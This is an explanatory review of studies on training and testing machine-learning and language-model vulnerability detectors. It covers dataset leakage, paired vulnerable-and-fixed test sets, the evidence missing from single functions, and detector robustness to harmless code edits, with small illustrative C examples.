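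A model trained on DiverseVul could score about 85% on a balanced test made from PrimeVul's pairs without being able to recognise new vulnerabilities. If it had memorised the answers for every pair the two datasets share, it would get 69.8% of the test right from memory and, by guessing, half of the remaining 30.2%.

Deleting exact copies solves only part of this problem, because a copy with one renamed variable is not detected. Two datasets built from the same fixes also share labelling mistakes and programming styles, which a model can exploit in both.

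### How BenchVul was made

Li and colleagues built BenchVul as a common test. It covers the 25 types on MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, with 50 vulnerable functions and their 50 fixed versions for each type.

The researchers began with the cleaned pairs from the seven datasets and updated the weakness labels using the US National Vulnerability Database. Only 43% of DiverseVul's labels had matched the database. A language model then discarded changes unrelated to security. The first author read the remaining candidates and kept a pair only if the vulnerability was real, had the right label and could be understood from the function alone. The last condition addresses Risse and colleagues' finding that some functions can't be judged in isolation. Seven researchers then checked a random sample of 275 pairs and accepted 253 of them, or 92%.

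Some weakness types had too few real examples. The merged datasets contained only 21 cases of hard-coded credentials, so at least 29 of BenchVul's 50 cases of this type must be artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the artificial pairs in four steps: it invented an application and an attack, wrote the vulnerable code, repaired it, and compared the two versions. GPT-4o then checked the result.

The repair step also added comments explaining the vulnerability and why the change removed it. If these comments stayed in the test code, a model could identify the fixed version from them alone.

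### Eight training sets, one test

Li and colleagues trained six language models on each of the seven datasets and on their new dataset, TitanVul. They removed any functions that the training data shared with BenchVul. The table gives the accuracy of UniXcoder, a small code model from 2022. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

| Training data | Held-out part of the same dataset | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only |
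|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.776 | 0.519 | 0.552 |
| CVEfixes | 0.713 | 0.607 | 0.621 |
| SafeCoder | 0.713 | 0.716 | 0.676 |
| CleanVul | 0.665 | 0.695 | 0.674 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.595 | 0.523 | 0.517 |
| DiverseVul | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.697 |
| TitanVul | 0.584 | 0.767 | 0.730 |
| PrimeVul | 0.549 | 0.64 | 0.706 |

When each model was tested on its own dataset, the one trained on BigVul scored highest, but it scored lowest on BenchVul. It correctly flagged 91% of BenchVul's vulnerable functions but also wrongly flagged 87% of the fixed ones as vulnerable.

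Accuracy was lower on independent data than on the same dataset for only three of the eight training sets and rose or stayed level for the other five, although Li and colleagues describe a general gap between the two. The table does show that the same-dataset score is a poor guide to which training data works better elsewhere. On the BenchVul test, accuracy ranges from 0.519 to 0.767 depending only on the training data.

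The researchers attribute this range to data quality. Earlier hand checks of six of the datasets estimated that between 25% (BigVul) and 90.6% (CleanVul) of entries were valid fixes, and the BenchVul scores follow the same order. But programming language also matters. BenchVul contains several languages, while PrimeVul and DiverseVul are mostly C and C++. On the C and C++ functions alone, PrimeVul trails TitanVul by about 2 points instead of 13, a gap that could easily be chance with only 460 functions. Li and colleagues conclude that the older datasets' weakness comes from quality, not language. That holds for BigVul and VulnPatchPairs, which stay near chance, but not for PrimeVul.

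### What TitanVul and BenchVul share

TitanVul contains 38,863 pairs from the same seven datasets as BenchVul. Three language-model agents filtered them. The first judged whether a change fixed a vulnerability, the second criticised that judgement, and the third weighed the judgement and the criticism and gave a score.

UniXcoder's accuracy rises from 0.584 on held-out TitanVul data to 0.767 on BenchVul. Li and colleagues interpret this as strong generalisation, but a model shouldn't normally do better on unfamiliar data unless that data is easier or has better labels. Better labels alone are unlikely to explain the increase. If labelling errors are random, about a third of TitanVul's test labels would have to be wrong for a model with a true accuracy of 0.767 to score 0.584.

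The random split into training and test data may also have lowered the first score. If a vulnerable function went into the training set and its fix into the test set, the model had been trained on almost the same code with the opposite label. Li and colleagues don't say whether they kept these pairs together. BenchVul is probably also an easier test, because its creators chose clear, self-contained cases.

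A further experiment helps separate the effect of shared sources from that of shared filtering. The researchers trained UniXcoder on all the public datasets combined, removing duplicates but not applying TitanVul's filter, and it scored 0.647 on BenchVul. Shared sources can't explain the whole result, then, and filtering seems to have added about 12 points. But BenchVul also went through a similar filter. The model may learn more about vulnerabilities from TitanVul, or the filter may simply select the same kind of example for both datasets. Testing on functions that other people had chosen from other sources would help distinguish these explanations.

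The benefit also depends on the model. Training on TitanVul worked well for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which scored 0.788. CodeBERT, an older code model, scored 0.504 after the same training and caught only 2% of the vulnerable functions. GraphCodeBERT scored higher with PrimeVul (0.669) than with TitanVul (0.560).

Li and colleagues then added 100 artificial vulnerable examples of each weakness type to TitanVul, and UniXcoder's accuracy rose to 0.874. The same generator, which uses Claude, also produced part of BenchVul, so UniXcoder may have learned patterns typical of Claude's code as well as the weaknesses. Separate scores for BenchVul's real and artificial functions would show how much of the gain carries over to real code.

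### Four detectors on four datasets

In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) trained four detectors on each of four datasets separately and tested every trained version on all four. Two of the detectors, LineVul and VulBERTa, are language models that read code as text. The other two, ReVeal and Devign, first turn a function into a graph of its structure.

The datasets differ in where their code comes from and how much of it is vulnerable. Juliet consists of artificial test programs from NIST. The Devign dataset, which shares its name with the detector, contains hand-labelled functions from two projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. BigVul and ICVul both come from real fixes, but ICVul is more carefully filtered. The share of vulnerable functions is 37% in Juliet, 46% in Devign, 6% in BigVul and 41% in ICVul.

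The table gives F1 in percent for LineVul and ReVeal. The last row, calculated from the shares above, gives the score a detector would get by flagging every function.

| Detector and training data | Tested on Juliet | Tested on Devign | Tested on BigVul | Tested on ICVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul, Juliet | 94.5 | 54.0 | 10.7 | 51.2 |
| LineVul, Devign | 53.1 | 60.1 | 9.3 | 55.9 |
| LineVul, BigVul | 0 | 1.9 | 91.0 | 13.1 |
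| LineVul, ICVul | 31.3 | 58.3 | 11.8 | 51.7 |
| ReVeal, Juliet | 72.9 | 57.0 | 9.9 | 54.9 |
| ReVeal, Devign | 51.6 | 63.8 | 12.2 | 48.9 |
| ReVeal, BigVul | 0.5 | 0.5 | 23.6 | 0.8 |
| ReVeal, ICVul | 42.6 | 53.6 | 9.1 | 58.2 |
| Flags everything | 54 | 63 | 11 | 58 |

Of the 24 cross-dataset scores, 22 are below those in the last row and the other two are barely above. VulBERTa and the Devign detector also transferred poorly. When tested on Juliet, VulBERTa had an F1 of 94.1 after training on Juliet and at most 54.4 after training on other datasets. For the Devign detector, the corresponding figures were 70.1 and 27.3.

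Lu and Lagaisse conclude that detectors do well on familiar data and much worse elsewhere. This fits the results for Juliet and for LineVul on BigVul. It fits less well for ICVul, where LineVul did poorly even on held-out functions from the same dataset. Its accuracy was 44%, compared with 59% for calling every function safe. ReVeal did no better on its own Devign data, where it flagged almost every function and was right half the time.

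The scores of detectors trained on BigVul may also exaggerate their failure to transfer. A model trained on data where 6% of functions are vulnerable learns to flag few functions, which greatly lowers its F1 on a dataset where 46% are vulnerable. It might still rank vulnerable functions above safe ones. Measuring how often it does would show whether the detector is useless or its threshold is too high for the new data.

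### Vulnerabilities newer than the models

Lu and Lagaisse next tested on vulnerabilities disclosed after the models were released, so the models couldn't have learned the answers from CVE records during training. Their dataset, VentiVul, covers 100 CVEs from the Linux kernel and 100 from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. They went through CVEs disclosed from May 1, 2025, in date order and kept each one that met fixed criteria, such as having a traceable fix in C or C++ code, until they had 100 per project.

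Lu and Lagaisse took 263 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions from the 200 CVEs. They also included the other functions in the same files and labelled them safe. The resulting set has 13,326 functions, of which 2% are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged all of them would have an F1 of 3.9%.

The date limit reduces data leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Developers sometimes publish a fix before the CVE record appears, and the companies that build language models rarely say exactly when their training data ends. The training data probably also includes older Linux and Chromium code, though without labels showing which functions were vulnerable.

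The table gives the results for the two trained detectors. Its false positive rates are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Lu and Lagaisse report.

| Detector and training data | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul, Juliet | 81% | 71% | 4.4% |
| LineVul, Devign | 100% | 99% | 3.9% |
| LineVul, BigVul | 35% | 18% | 6.9% |
| LineVul, ICVul | 65% | 58% | 4.3% |
| ReVeal, Juliet | 62% | 54% | 4.0% |
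| ReVeal, Devign | 99% | 90% | 3.9% |
| ReVeal, BigVul | 24% | 8% | 8.7% |
| ReVeal, ICVul | 94% | 95% | 3.5% |

Training on BigVul gave the worst transfer in the earlier matrix but the best results here, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.58 for ReVeal and 0.59 for LineVul. Detectors trained on BigVul raise few alarms, which suits data in which few functions are vulnerable. Even so, about 95% of the alarms from both detectors were false. LineVul's result also came entirely from Chromium, where it flagged at least one vulnerable function for 76% of the CVEs. It flagged no vulnerable functions for the Linux CVEs.

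The two detectors weren't tested on the same functions. ReVeal's percentages correspond to 131 vulnerable functions from 111 CVEs, only 14 of them in Chromium. It probably couldn't build graphs for the other functions, since Lu and Lagaisse mention that some detectors exclude functions they can't convert. Therefore, ReVeal's small lead in F1 is not evidence that it is the better detector.

Lu and Lagaisse also tested four open-weight language models, which anyone can download, without training them further. All four came out before May 2025. They tried each model with instructions alone, with a few worked examples, and with a request to reason step by step. The table gives F1, followed in brackets by the share of CVEs for which the model flagged at least one vulnerable function.

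| Model | Instructions only | With examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 3.7% (9%) | 3.0% (7.5%) | 3.0% (14.5%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 4.3% (34%) | 3.6% (7.5%) | 4.9% (23.5%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.1% (5%) | 0.8% (1%) | 1.4% (7.5%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4.1% (20%) | 5.4% (46%) | 4.7% (8.5%) |

Most of the trained detectors flagged too much code as vulnerable, while the language models missed most of the vulnerabilities. No prompting method was best for all four language models. Answers in the wrong format lowered some scores. When Lu and Lagaisse counted only well-formed answers, Qwen2.5-Coder's F1 with step-by-step reasoning rose from 3.0% to 8.2%. No detector or language model correctly classified both the vulnerable and the fixed version in more than 6% of pairs.

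The first version of the study used only 20 Linux CVEs but tested commercial models, including GPT-5. GPT-5 found 1 of 25 vulnerable functions when given a whole file and asked to name them, but flagged 14 of the same 25 when given one function at a time. The sample is small, and GPT-5 came out after May 2025, but the difference shows that a score can depend heavily on how the question is asked.

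VentiVul is newer than the training sets, but it also differs from them in its projects and its share of vulnerable functions, so poor results on it don't prove that newness is the problem. Testing the same models on older Linux and Chromium vulnerabilities, collected in the same way, would isolate the effect of time. VentiVul also lacks BenchVul's rule that a function must make sense on its own, so some of its functions may be impossible to judge without the surrounding code.

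### Unseen weakness types and an unseen language

Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, report much better transfer from a model that reasons before it answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning that two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote about thousands of vulnerable and safe code samples. They kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer. For comparison, they trained another copy of the Qwen model to give only the answer.

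For this training, Nie and colleagues used Python, C and C++ but no Java. They held back 6 weakness types in Python and 14 in C and C++ for testing. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Python, all types | Python, unseen types | C, all types | C, unseen types | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Answer only | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |

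The answer-only model is better on the full Python and C tests but clearly worse on the unseen weakness types. This is good evidence that learning to reason helps with unfamiliar weaknesses. The Python evidence is weak, though, because the whole Python test has only 142 samples and the six unseen types probably account for a few dozen.

These tests differ less from the training data than BenchVul or VentiVul do. The held-out weakness types come from the same datasets as the training examples, so the projects, labelling methods and code style stay largely the same.

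The Java test is similar. All 5,809 samples come from Juliet, whose C and C++ programs were in the training data. Juliet's test cases are systematically generated, so the model may recognise the same kind of test case in a new language. Qwen2.5's original training almost certainly included a lot of Java too. The result still beats flagging every sample, which would give an F1 of at most 0.69. But it only shows transfer between languages within one artificial collection, and LineVul's scores above show that success on Juliet can be a poor guide to performance on real code.

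Nie and colleagues removed any sample that shared 20 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) with one on the other side of the split, which catches many near-copies that a search for exact matches would miss. They also removed comments from the Juliet programs and replaced function names containing "good" or "bad". They dropped functions from PrimeVul that couldn't be judged without more context, so their test, like BenchVul, leaves out many of the cases that VentiVul may contain.

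Their strongest evidence of transfer comes from outside these datasets. They gave the model a tool for looking up related functions and ran it on the latest versions of five popular software projects, where it found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The model can't have memorised labels for flaws that nobody had reported. However, we don't know how many vulnerabilities it missed, so this result can't be compared with the detection rates on VentiVul.

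### Cleaner data and longer inputs

Safdar and colleagues tried to improve transfer by changing the training data and the length of code a model can read. Their dataset, VulGate, combines ten older collections, including PrimeVul, with vulnerabilities published up to May 2025. After they removed duplicates and wrong labels, it contained 236,663 functions, about half of them vulnerable. Most of the safe functions closely resemble vulnerable ones.

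Doubling the maximum input from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised UniXcoder's F1 on BigVul from 84.7% to 94.2%. The longer input presumably helps because a model can't find a flaw in the part of a function that was cut off.

The researchers then trained two models on VulGate and tested both on three outside datasets. The models were CodeBERT, which can read only 512 tokens, and a version of UniXcoder with extra training on C and C++.

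| Test set | Vulnerable functions | Safe functions | CodeBERT F1 | UniXcoder F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 7,422 | 7,164 | 87.0% | 89.1% |
| Linux, 2024 and 2025 | 78 | 1,805 | 75.3% | 76.4% |
| Code written by Claude | 150 | 150 | 17.3% | 64.8% |

Safdar and colleagues report a performance drop of only 4% to 6% on PrimeVul, compared with more than 40 points in earlier work, and call this a breakthrough. This figure compares models trained and tested on BigVul with models trained on VulGate and tested on PrimeVul. Because both the training and test data changed, it doesn't measure how much any one model's performance dropped.

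A bigger problem with the comparison to earlier work is that half of the functions in this test are vulnerable, while the earlier F1 scores of about 21% came from PrimeVul with its natural share of around 3%. UniXcoder's precision and recall here imply a false positive rate of about 14%. With that rate and the same recall, its F1 on the whole of PrimeVul would be about 28%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the higher share of vulnerable functions in this test.

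It also isn't clear what this test set contains. Safdar and colleagues say they removed everything that overlapped with VulGate, but the test set has more vulnerable functions than the 6,968 they list for all of PrimeVul. No detector trained on uncleaned data was run on the outside test sets, so the effect of cleaning on transfer remains unmeasured.

Both models scored lowest on the code written by Claude, the only test set that didn't come from public fixes. UniXcoder missed half of the vulnerable functions in it, and CodeBERT missed about 90%.

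The Linux result is harder to dismiss because only 4% of those functions are vulnerable. UniXcoder found 50 of the 78 vulnerable functions with about three false alarms, and CodeBERT found 64 with about 28. LineVul is also built on CodeBERT, but the version trained on BigVul found no vulnerabilities in VentiVul's Linux functions.

VulGate's training data runs to May 2025, so it may include Linux fixes from the same months as the test, while LineVul learned from much older code. The choice of safe functions may matter even more. VentiVul's safe functions come from the same files as the vulnerable ones, which makes them hard to tell apart. Safdar and colleagues don't say where their safe functions come from. If they come from other parts of the kernel, a detector could succeed by recognising the part of the kernel instead of the flaw. Both teams have released their data, so someone could remove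 any overlap between VulGate and VentiVul, train a detector on the first and test it on the second.

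## Telling vulnerable code from its own fix

A test of vulnerability detection needs both vulnerable and harmless functions, and its difficulty depends largely on which harmless functions it includes. Three invented C functions show why.

```c
/* Vulnerable: reads one byte too far when i equals len */
char byte_at(const char *buf, size_t len, size_t i) {
    if (i > len) return 0;
    return buf[i];
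}

/* The same function after its fix */
char byte_at(const char *buf, size_t len, size_t i) {
    if (i >= len) return 0;
    return buf[i];
}

/* Unrelated and safe */
int is_weekend(int day) {
    return day == 6 || day == 7;
}
```

A buffer of `len` bytes has positions 0 to `len` − 1, so the vulnerable version allows one position too many. The fix adds a single character. A model can tell the vulnerable function from `is_weekend` by topic alone, for example by flagging all code that reads from a buffer, but that rule also flags the fixed version.

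Paired tests became common after *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, which includes 5,480 pairs of vulnerable and patched code. The two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. A model reads each version separately and gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable one and clears the patched one. It gets no credit for flagging both, clearing both, or reversing the two. GPT-4, the best model in the paper's test, got 12.9% of the pairs right, while random guessing got 22.7%. Lu and Lagaisse applied the same scoring rule to VentiVul.

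### Two datasets with the same vulnerable functions

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of harmless functions matters. Its framework, TrapEval, merges C and C++ code from PrimeVul, DiverseVul and CVEfixes into two datasets with the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. The patched dataset adds 19,418 fixed versions of those functions, while the unrelated dataset adds 19,418 safe functions with no vulnerable counterpart.

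The researchers fine-tuned five models on 90% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. They trained one version of each model to answer directly and another to write out its reasoning first. A larger model, such as GPT-5.4, wrote the reasoning used in training. It was given the code, the correct label, the weakness type and the developer's description of the change, and explained why the label was right. The five models have 7 to 8 billion parameters. They date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

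The table gives F1 in percent, with the training dataset named before the test dataset. The last row gives the score for flagging every function as vulnerable, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in the test sets, about 57%.

| Model | Patched, patched | Patched, unrelated | Unrelated, patched | Unrelated, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 66.06 | 65.85 | 72.69 | 83.65 |
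| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, direct | 66.39 | 67.47 | 72.86 | 83.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 68.02 | 67.14 | 72.46 | 83.72 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B, direct | 65.49 | 65.92 | 72.39 | 78.18 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, direct | 58.85 | 61.86 | 72.65 | 82.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 54.33 | 53.82 | 60.92 | 67.43 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, reasoning | 56.92 | 55.91 | 61.17 | 68.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 59.75 | 59.81 | 63.67 | 70.66 |
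| DeepSeek-LLM-7B, reasoning | 52.67 | 48.29 | 52.70 | 54.81 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, reasoning | 55.56 | 55.57 | 58.78 | 63.64 |
| Flags everything | 73 | 72 | 73 | 72 |

The next table gives recall and the false positive rate for the same tests, in percent.

| Model | Patched, patched | Patched, unrelated | Unrelated, patched | Unrelated, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 72 / 62 | 77 / 75 | 97 / 94 | 84 / 23 |
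| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, direct | 72 / 61 | 82 / 80 | 98 / 94 | 84 / 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 78 / 68 | 82 / 83 | 97 / 94 | 85 / 24 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B, direct | 73 / 68 | 80 / 78 | 97 / 95 | 80 / 30 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, direct | 57 / 46 | 60 / 63 | 97 / 95 | 84 / 25 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 49 / 43 | 50 / 48 | 63 / 60 | 61 / 27 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, reasoning | 54 / 47 | 54 / 51 | 64 / 61 | 62 / 25 |
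| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 60 / 54 | 61 / 56 | 69 / 65 | 67 / 30 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B, reasoning | 46 / 41 | 46 / 48 | 46 / 40 | 45 / 21 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, reasoning | 53 / 50 | 54 / 52 | 59 / 54 | 56 / 25 |

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the direct version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scores 83.88% with unrelated functions and 66.39% with patched ones. The 17-point gap understates the difference, because flagging every function as vulnerable would score 73% on the patched dataset. The model's balanced accuracy falls from 81% to 56%, close to chance.

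Huang and colleagues also report that models transfer better from unrelated to patched data than the other way round, but this is an artefact of F1. The direct models have an F1 of about 72% on the patched dataset because they flag nearly every function as vulnerable, including at least 94% of the fixed ones. Balanced accuracy is between 48% and 53% for every model in both directions, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

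The transfer results probably also suffer from data leakage. Qwen3-8B, trained on the unrelated dataset, catches 97% of the vulnerable functions in the patched test set but only 84% of those in the unrelated test set. It classifies each function separately and its settings make its answers repeatable, so the two percentages should match if the test sets contained the same vulnerable functions. The researchers probably split the two datasets separately, which would put most of the vulnerable functions from one test set into the other dataset's training data. A model that has memorised a function as vulnerable will tend to flag its nearly identical fix. The false positive rates of 94% and 95% may therefore be higher than they would be for fixes of new vulnerabilities. The same-dataset results don't have this problem, because each split kept all functions from one fix on the same side.

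Wrong labels are another reason for low scores on patched pairs. Ding and colleagues list label accuracies of 60% for vulnerable functions in DiverseVul and 52% for those in CVEfixes. If a function never had a flaw, a detector that looks for flaws can't tell its "vulnerable" version from its "fixed" one. In the unrelated dataset, a model could still predict such a function's label by learning what kinds of code usually get security fixes.

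### What written reasoning gained and cost

Huang and colleagues conclude that written reasoning reduces false alarms on fixed code. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on the unrelated dataset, the false positive rate on patched data fell from 94% to 65%, but recall fell almost as much, from 97% to 69%. The model flagged less code overall but was only slightly better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code, with balanced accuracy rising from 51% to 52%.

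On the unrelated dataset, reasoning lowered recall by 18 to 34 points. It also raised the false positive rate for three of the five models.

The way the researchers produced the training explanations may have contributed. The larger model was given each label before it wrote its explanation, so when code was wrongly labeled vulnerable, it had to explain a flaw that wasn't there. Nie and colleagues, whose reasoning model did better on unseen weakness types, kept only explanations that reached the right answer.

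Edits that preserved the code's meaning hurt the reasoning models less than the direct models. Huang and colleagues made seven copies of each test function and made one such edit to each copy. They renamed the parameters or the function, or added comments, spaces, line breaks, code that can never run, or an unused second function. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the direct models, but mostly by no more than 1.1 points for the reasoning models.

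This stability means little on patched data, because the models were already close to guessing, but it means more on the unrelated dataset, where the reasoning models had a balanced accuracy of 62% to 69%. Every direct model would still be ahead of its reasoning version there after a drop of 7.2 points. Every model also received the same edits, which is a milder test than choosing edits to defeat a particular detector.

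### Whether models follow the size of the fix

Huang and colleagues argue that the direct models rely partly on how much text a fix changes, rather than on security logic. They measured the similarity of each pair with CodeBLEU, which compares two pieces of code by wording, syntax and how data moves through them. For this experiment, they retrained the models on complete pairs only. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 54% on the most similar pairs to 64% on the least similar.

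Over the whole test set, similarity and performance are very weakly related. Their rank correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, was between −0.03 and −0.07 for the five direct models. Squaring these values shows that one ranking accounts for at most about half a percent of the variation in the other. The correlations are statistically significant because the test set contains thousands of functions, and in a sample that large even a tiny correlation can be distinguished from zero.

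A 10-point rise in accuracy is compatible with such a weak correlation because only about 8% of the functions in the five similarity groups were in the least similar one. The models read one version at a time and can't compare it with the other, so the rise doesn't show that they rely on textual difference. A larger fix may leave more evidence in the code, such as several new checks instead of one changed character. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nearly identical pairs are harder for anyone, including human experts.

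A more direct test would edit the fixed versions so that their text differs more from the vulnerable versions but the code behaves the same. If accuracy rose, the models would be responding to how the code is written, not to whether it is vulnerable.

The correlation was not statistically significant for the reasoning models, but this isn't good evidence that they use security logic, since their scores were near chance at every level of similarity.

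### Newer models on the same kind of test

More recent models also tend to give both versions the same answer. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models through their developers' or hosts' interfaces, without fine-tuning. They asked each model about each function three times and took the majority answer. The table gives the results for 1,000 pairs, in percent. Some of these models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, have since been superseded.

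| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 67.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 59.0 |
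| Coin toss | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 because it flags the most code, but it labels both functions correctly in fewer pairs than four of the other six models. The share of pairs with both labels right can also mislead, since flipping a coin would score higher than every model except Grok 4.3. A detector that flags each function with probability p, regardless of the code, gets both labels right in p(1 − p) of the pairs and both wrong in the same share. At p = 0.5, both shares are 25%.

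Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones removes this effect. Recall is the share of pairs with both right plus the share with both flagged, and the false positive rate is the share with both flagged plus the share reversed. Therefore

recall − false positive rate = both right − reversed

balanced accuracy = (1 + both right − reversed) / 2

This gives a balanced accuracy of 61% for Grok 4.3, 58% for Opus 4.8 and 55% for GPT-5.2. GPT-4 in 2024 also looks better on this measure. It got 73 of 564 pairs right and reversed 47, which is slightly better than guessing, even though its share of correct pairs is lower.

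Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the models' answers, which is true of most answers but not all. Opus 4.8 rarely gave the two versions different answers, but when it did, it was correct about nine times out of ten, compared with about two in three for Qwen3-8B. The researchers also tested 61 smaller open models, and 37 of them did not measurably beat chance.

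The models' internal values may contain more useful information than their answers. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the values that open models compute while reading a function. For pairs of nearly equal length, it typically ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one 78% of the time. For pairs in which the fix removed code, it did so only 55% of the time. The classifier had probably learned to recognise code that fixes tend to add, which is helpful but not the same as understanding the flaw.

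Fixes often add code, so a model that sees both versions together can also use length to pick the vulnerable one. *TREAT* (2025) presents 200 PrimeVul pairs this way. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection, which includes many PrimeVul pairs, the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of cases, so always calling the shorter version vulnerable would beat every model in the table. Showing one version at a time prevents this direct comparison.

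### Flaws that one function cannot show

Paired tests may be unfair if the evidence lies outside the function. Even `byte_at` is harmless if every caller passes text with a terminating zero byte after its `len` characters, as C programs often do, because the extra byte is then part of the buffer.

Risse and colleagues had two security researchers examine 300 functions labelled vulnerable in three popular datasets. The researchers confirmed 151 as vulnerable and judged that identifying each one required information from outside the function, usually about the arguments it receives or the other functions it calls. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, they could also invent a setting in which the function would be vulnerable.

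Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, found a lower share. They gave 138 vulnerable functions, with a summary of each flaw, to Claude Opus 4.8, which judged that 99 of them (72%) needed outside evidence. Knowing the flaw in advance may have made some functions seem easier to judge than they are.

Whether a model finds a flaw also depends on what it already knows. *VULPO* (2025) describes CVE-2025-21982, a flaw in which a Linux function uses a helper function's result without checking whether it is empty. The helper returns an empty result when memory runs out, but the calling function's code doesn't show this. Qwen3-4B consistently called such code safe when it saw only the calling function, but found the flaw when it was also given the helper's code. A model that had already learned how this common helper behaves wouldn't need to see its code.

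Missing context limits how high a fair score can be. If 72% of pairs were impossible to judge, a detector that gave both versions the same answer in those pairs and judged the rest perfectly would get only 28% right. Grok 4.3's 25% would then be a good result, but nobody has measured the share of impossible pairs in that test.

A single function may still contain useful evidence of whether it is vulnerable, despite Risse and colleagues' finding. They asked whether the code alone was enough to decide, but a detector can beat chance with weaker evidence. Opus 4.8 got 177 pairs right and reversed 19, which would be very unlikely if nothing in the two versions helped it tell them apart. Some of the clues may come from the habits of people who write fixes, and the model may have seen some of the public pairs in training.

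The objection also gives more reason to doubt high scores on unrelated functions, because TrapEval's two datasets contain the same vulnerable functions and so lack the same context. Risse and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone to show how well a model can score without finding the flaw. It had an F1 of 86% on BigVul, compared with 96% for the best published detector.

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look up related code before answering. It got 37.8% of PrimeVul pairs right on projects it hadn't trained on, compared with 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, which saw only the function. But their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 63.3% and 62.1%. By the formula above, the smaller model reversed about 11% of the pairs and Opus 4.7 about 3%, so most of the smaller model's lead came from giving the two versions in a pair different answers more often.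 JitVul, an older agent that could also look up a function's callers and the functions it calls, got only 5.1% of the pairs right. Running the same model with and without access to the surrounding code would show how much that code helps.

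## Vulnerability detectors after harmless changes to the code

If an edit leaves a function's flaw in place, a detector should give the same answer before and after it. Researchers call this property invariance. Here is the vulnerable `byte_at` function from the previous section with new names and its condition turned round:

```c
/* Still reads one byte too far when k equals n */
char fetch(const char *data, size_t n, size_t k) {
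    if (k <= n) return data[k];
    return 0;
}
```

The changed code does the same thing as the original for every input, including reading a byte it shouldn't. A detector that flags one version but not the other is wrong about one of them, and a tester can tell this without knowing the correct label.

### Kinds of edit and how to check them

Most studies change names, add or remove comments, add inactive code, or rewrite conditions and loops in an equivalent form. Inactive code is either a branch whose condition is never true or a block that the C preprocessor removes before compilation.

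Comments and removed blocks are not in the compiled program, so they can't affect what it does. Renaming can cause errors if the new name is already in use, and a mistake in a rewritten condition could remove the flaw or add another.

Researchers often check edited functions with a parser such as Tree-sitter, which works out the structure of the code and marks any parts it can't interpret. A function taken out of its program often has such parts before anyone edits it, so researchers check whether the edit adds more. A compiler is stricter because it also checks names and types, but it needs definitions that most datasets leave out. Neither tool shows that the edited function behaves like the original; testing that requires building and running the whole program.

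### Edits not aimed at any model

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, applied four kinds of rewrite to a PrimeVul test set of 23,144 functions. They negated conditions, split compound conditions into separate ones, converted loops from one form to another, and reversed comparisons ("a is less than b" became "b is greater than a"). They made a separate variant for each place where a rewrite was possible, 48,182 in total.

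The models were fine-tuned detectors that have since been superseded. On average, their performance fell by 1.3% when the researchers split conditions and by 15.8% when they negated them. UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average across the rewrites. Part of the 15.8% drop may come from how the variants were counted. Each condition in a function produces a separate variant, so the edited set leaves out functions without conditions and contains more long, branching functions than the original set. Comparing each variant with its own original would remove this effect.

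The same study found that layout can matter more than names. PDBERT, a small code model trained on functions with line breaks, lost about 6.9% when the researchers removed the breaks. Replacing all variable names and text strings with neutral placeholders lowered average balanced accuracy by only 1%. The models raised fewer false alarms on the masked code but missed more vulnerabilities.

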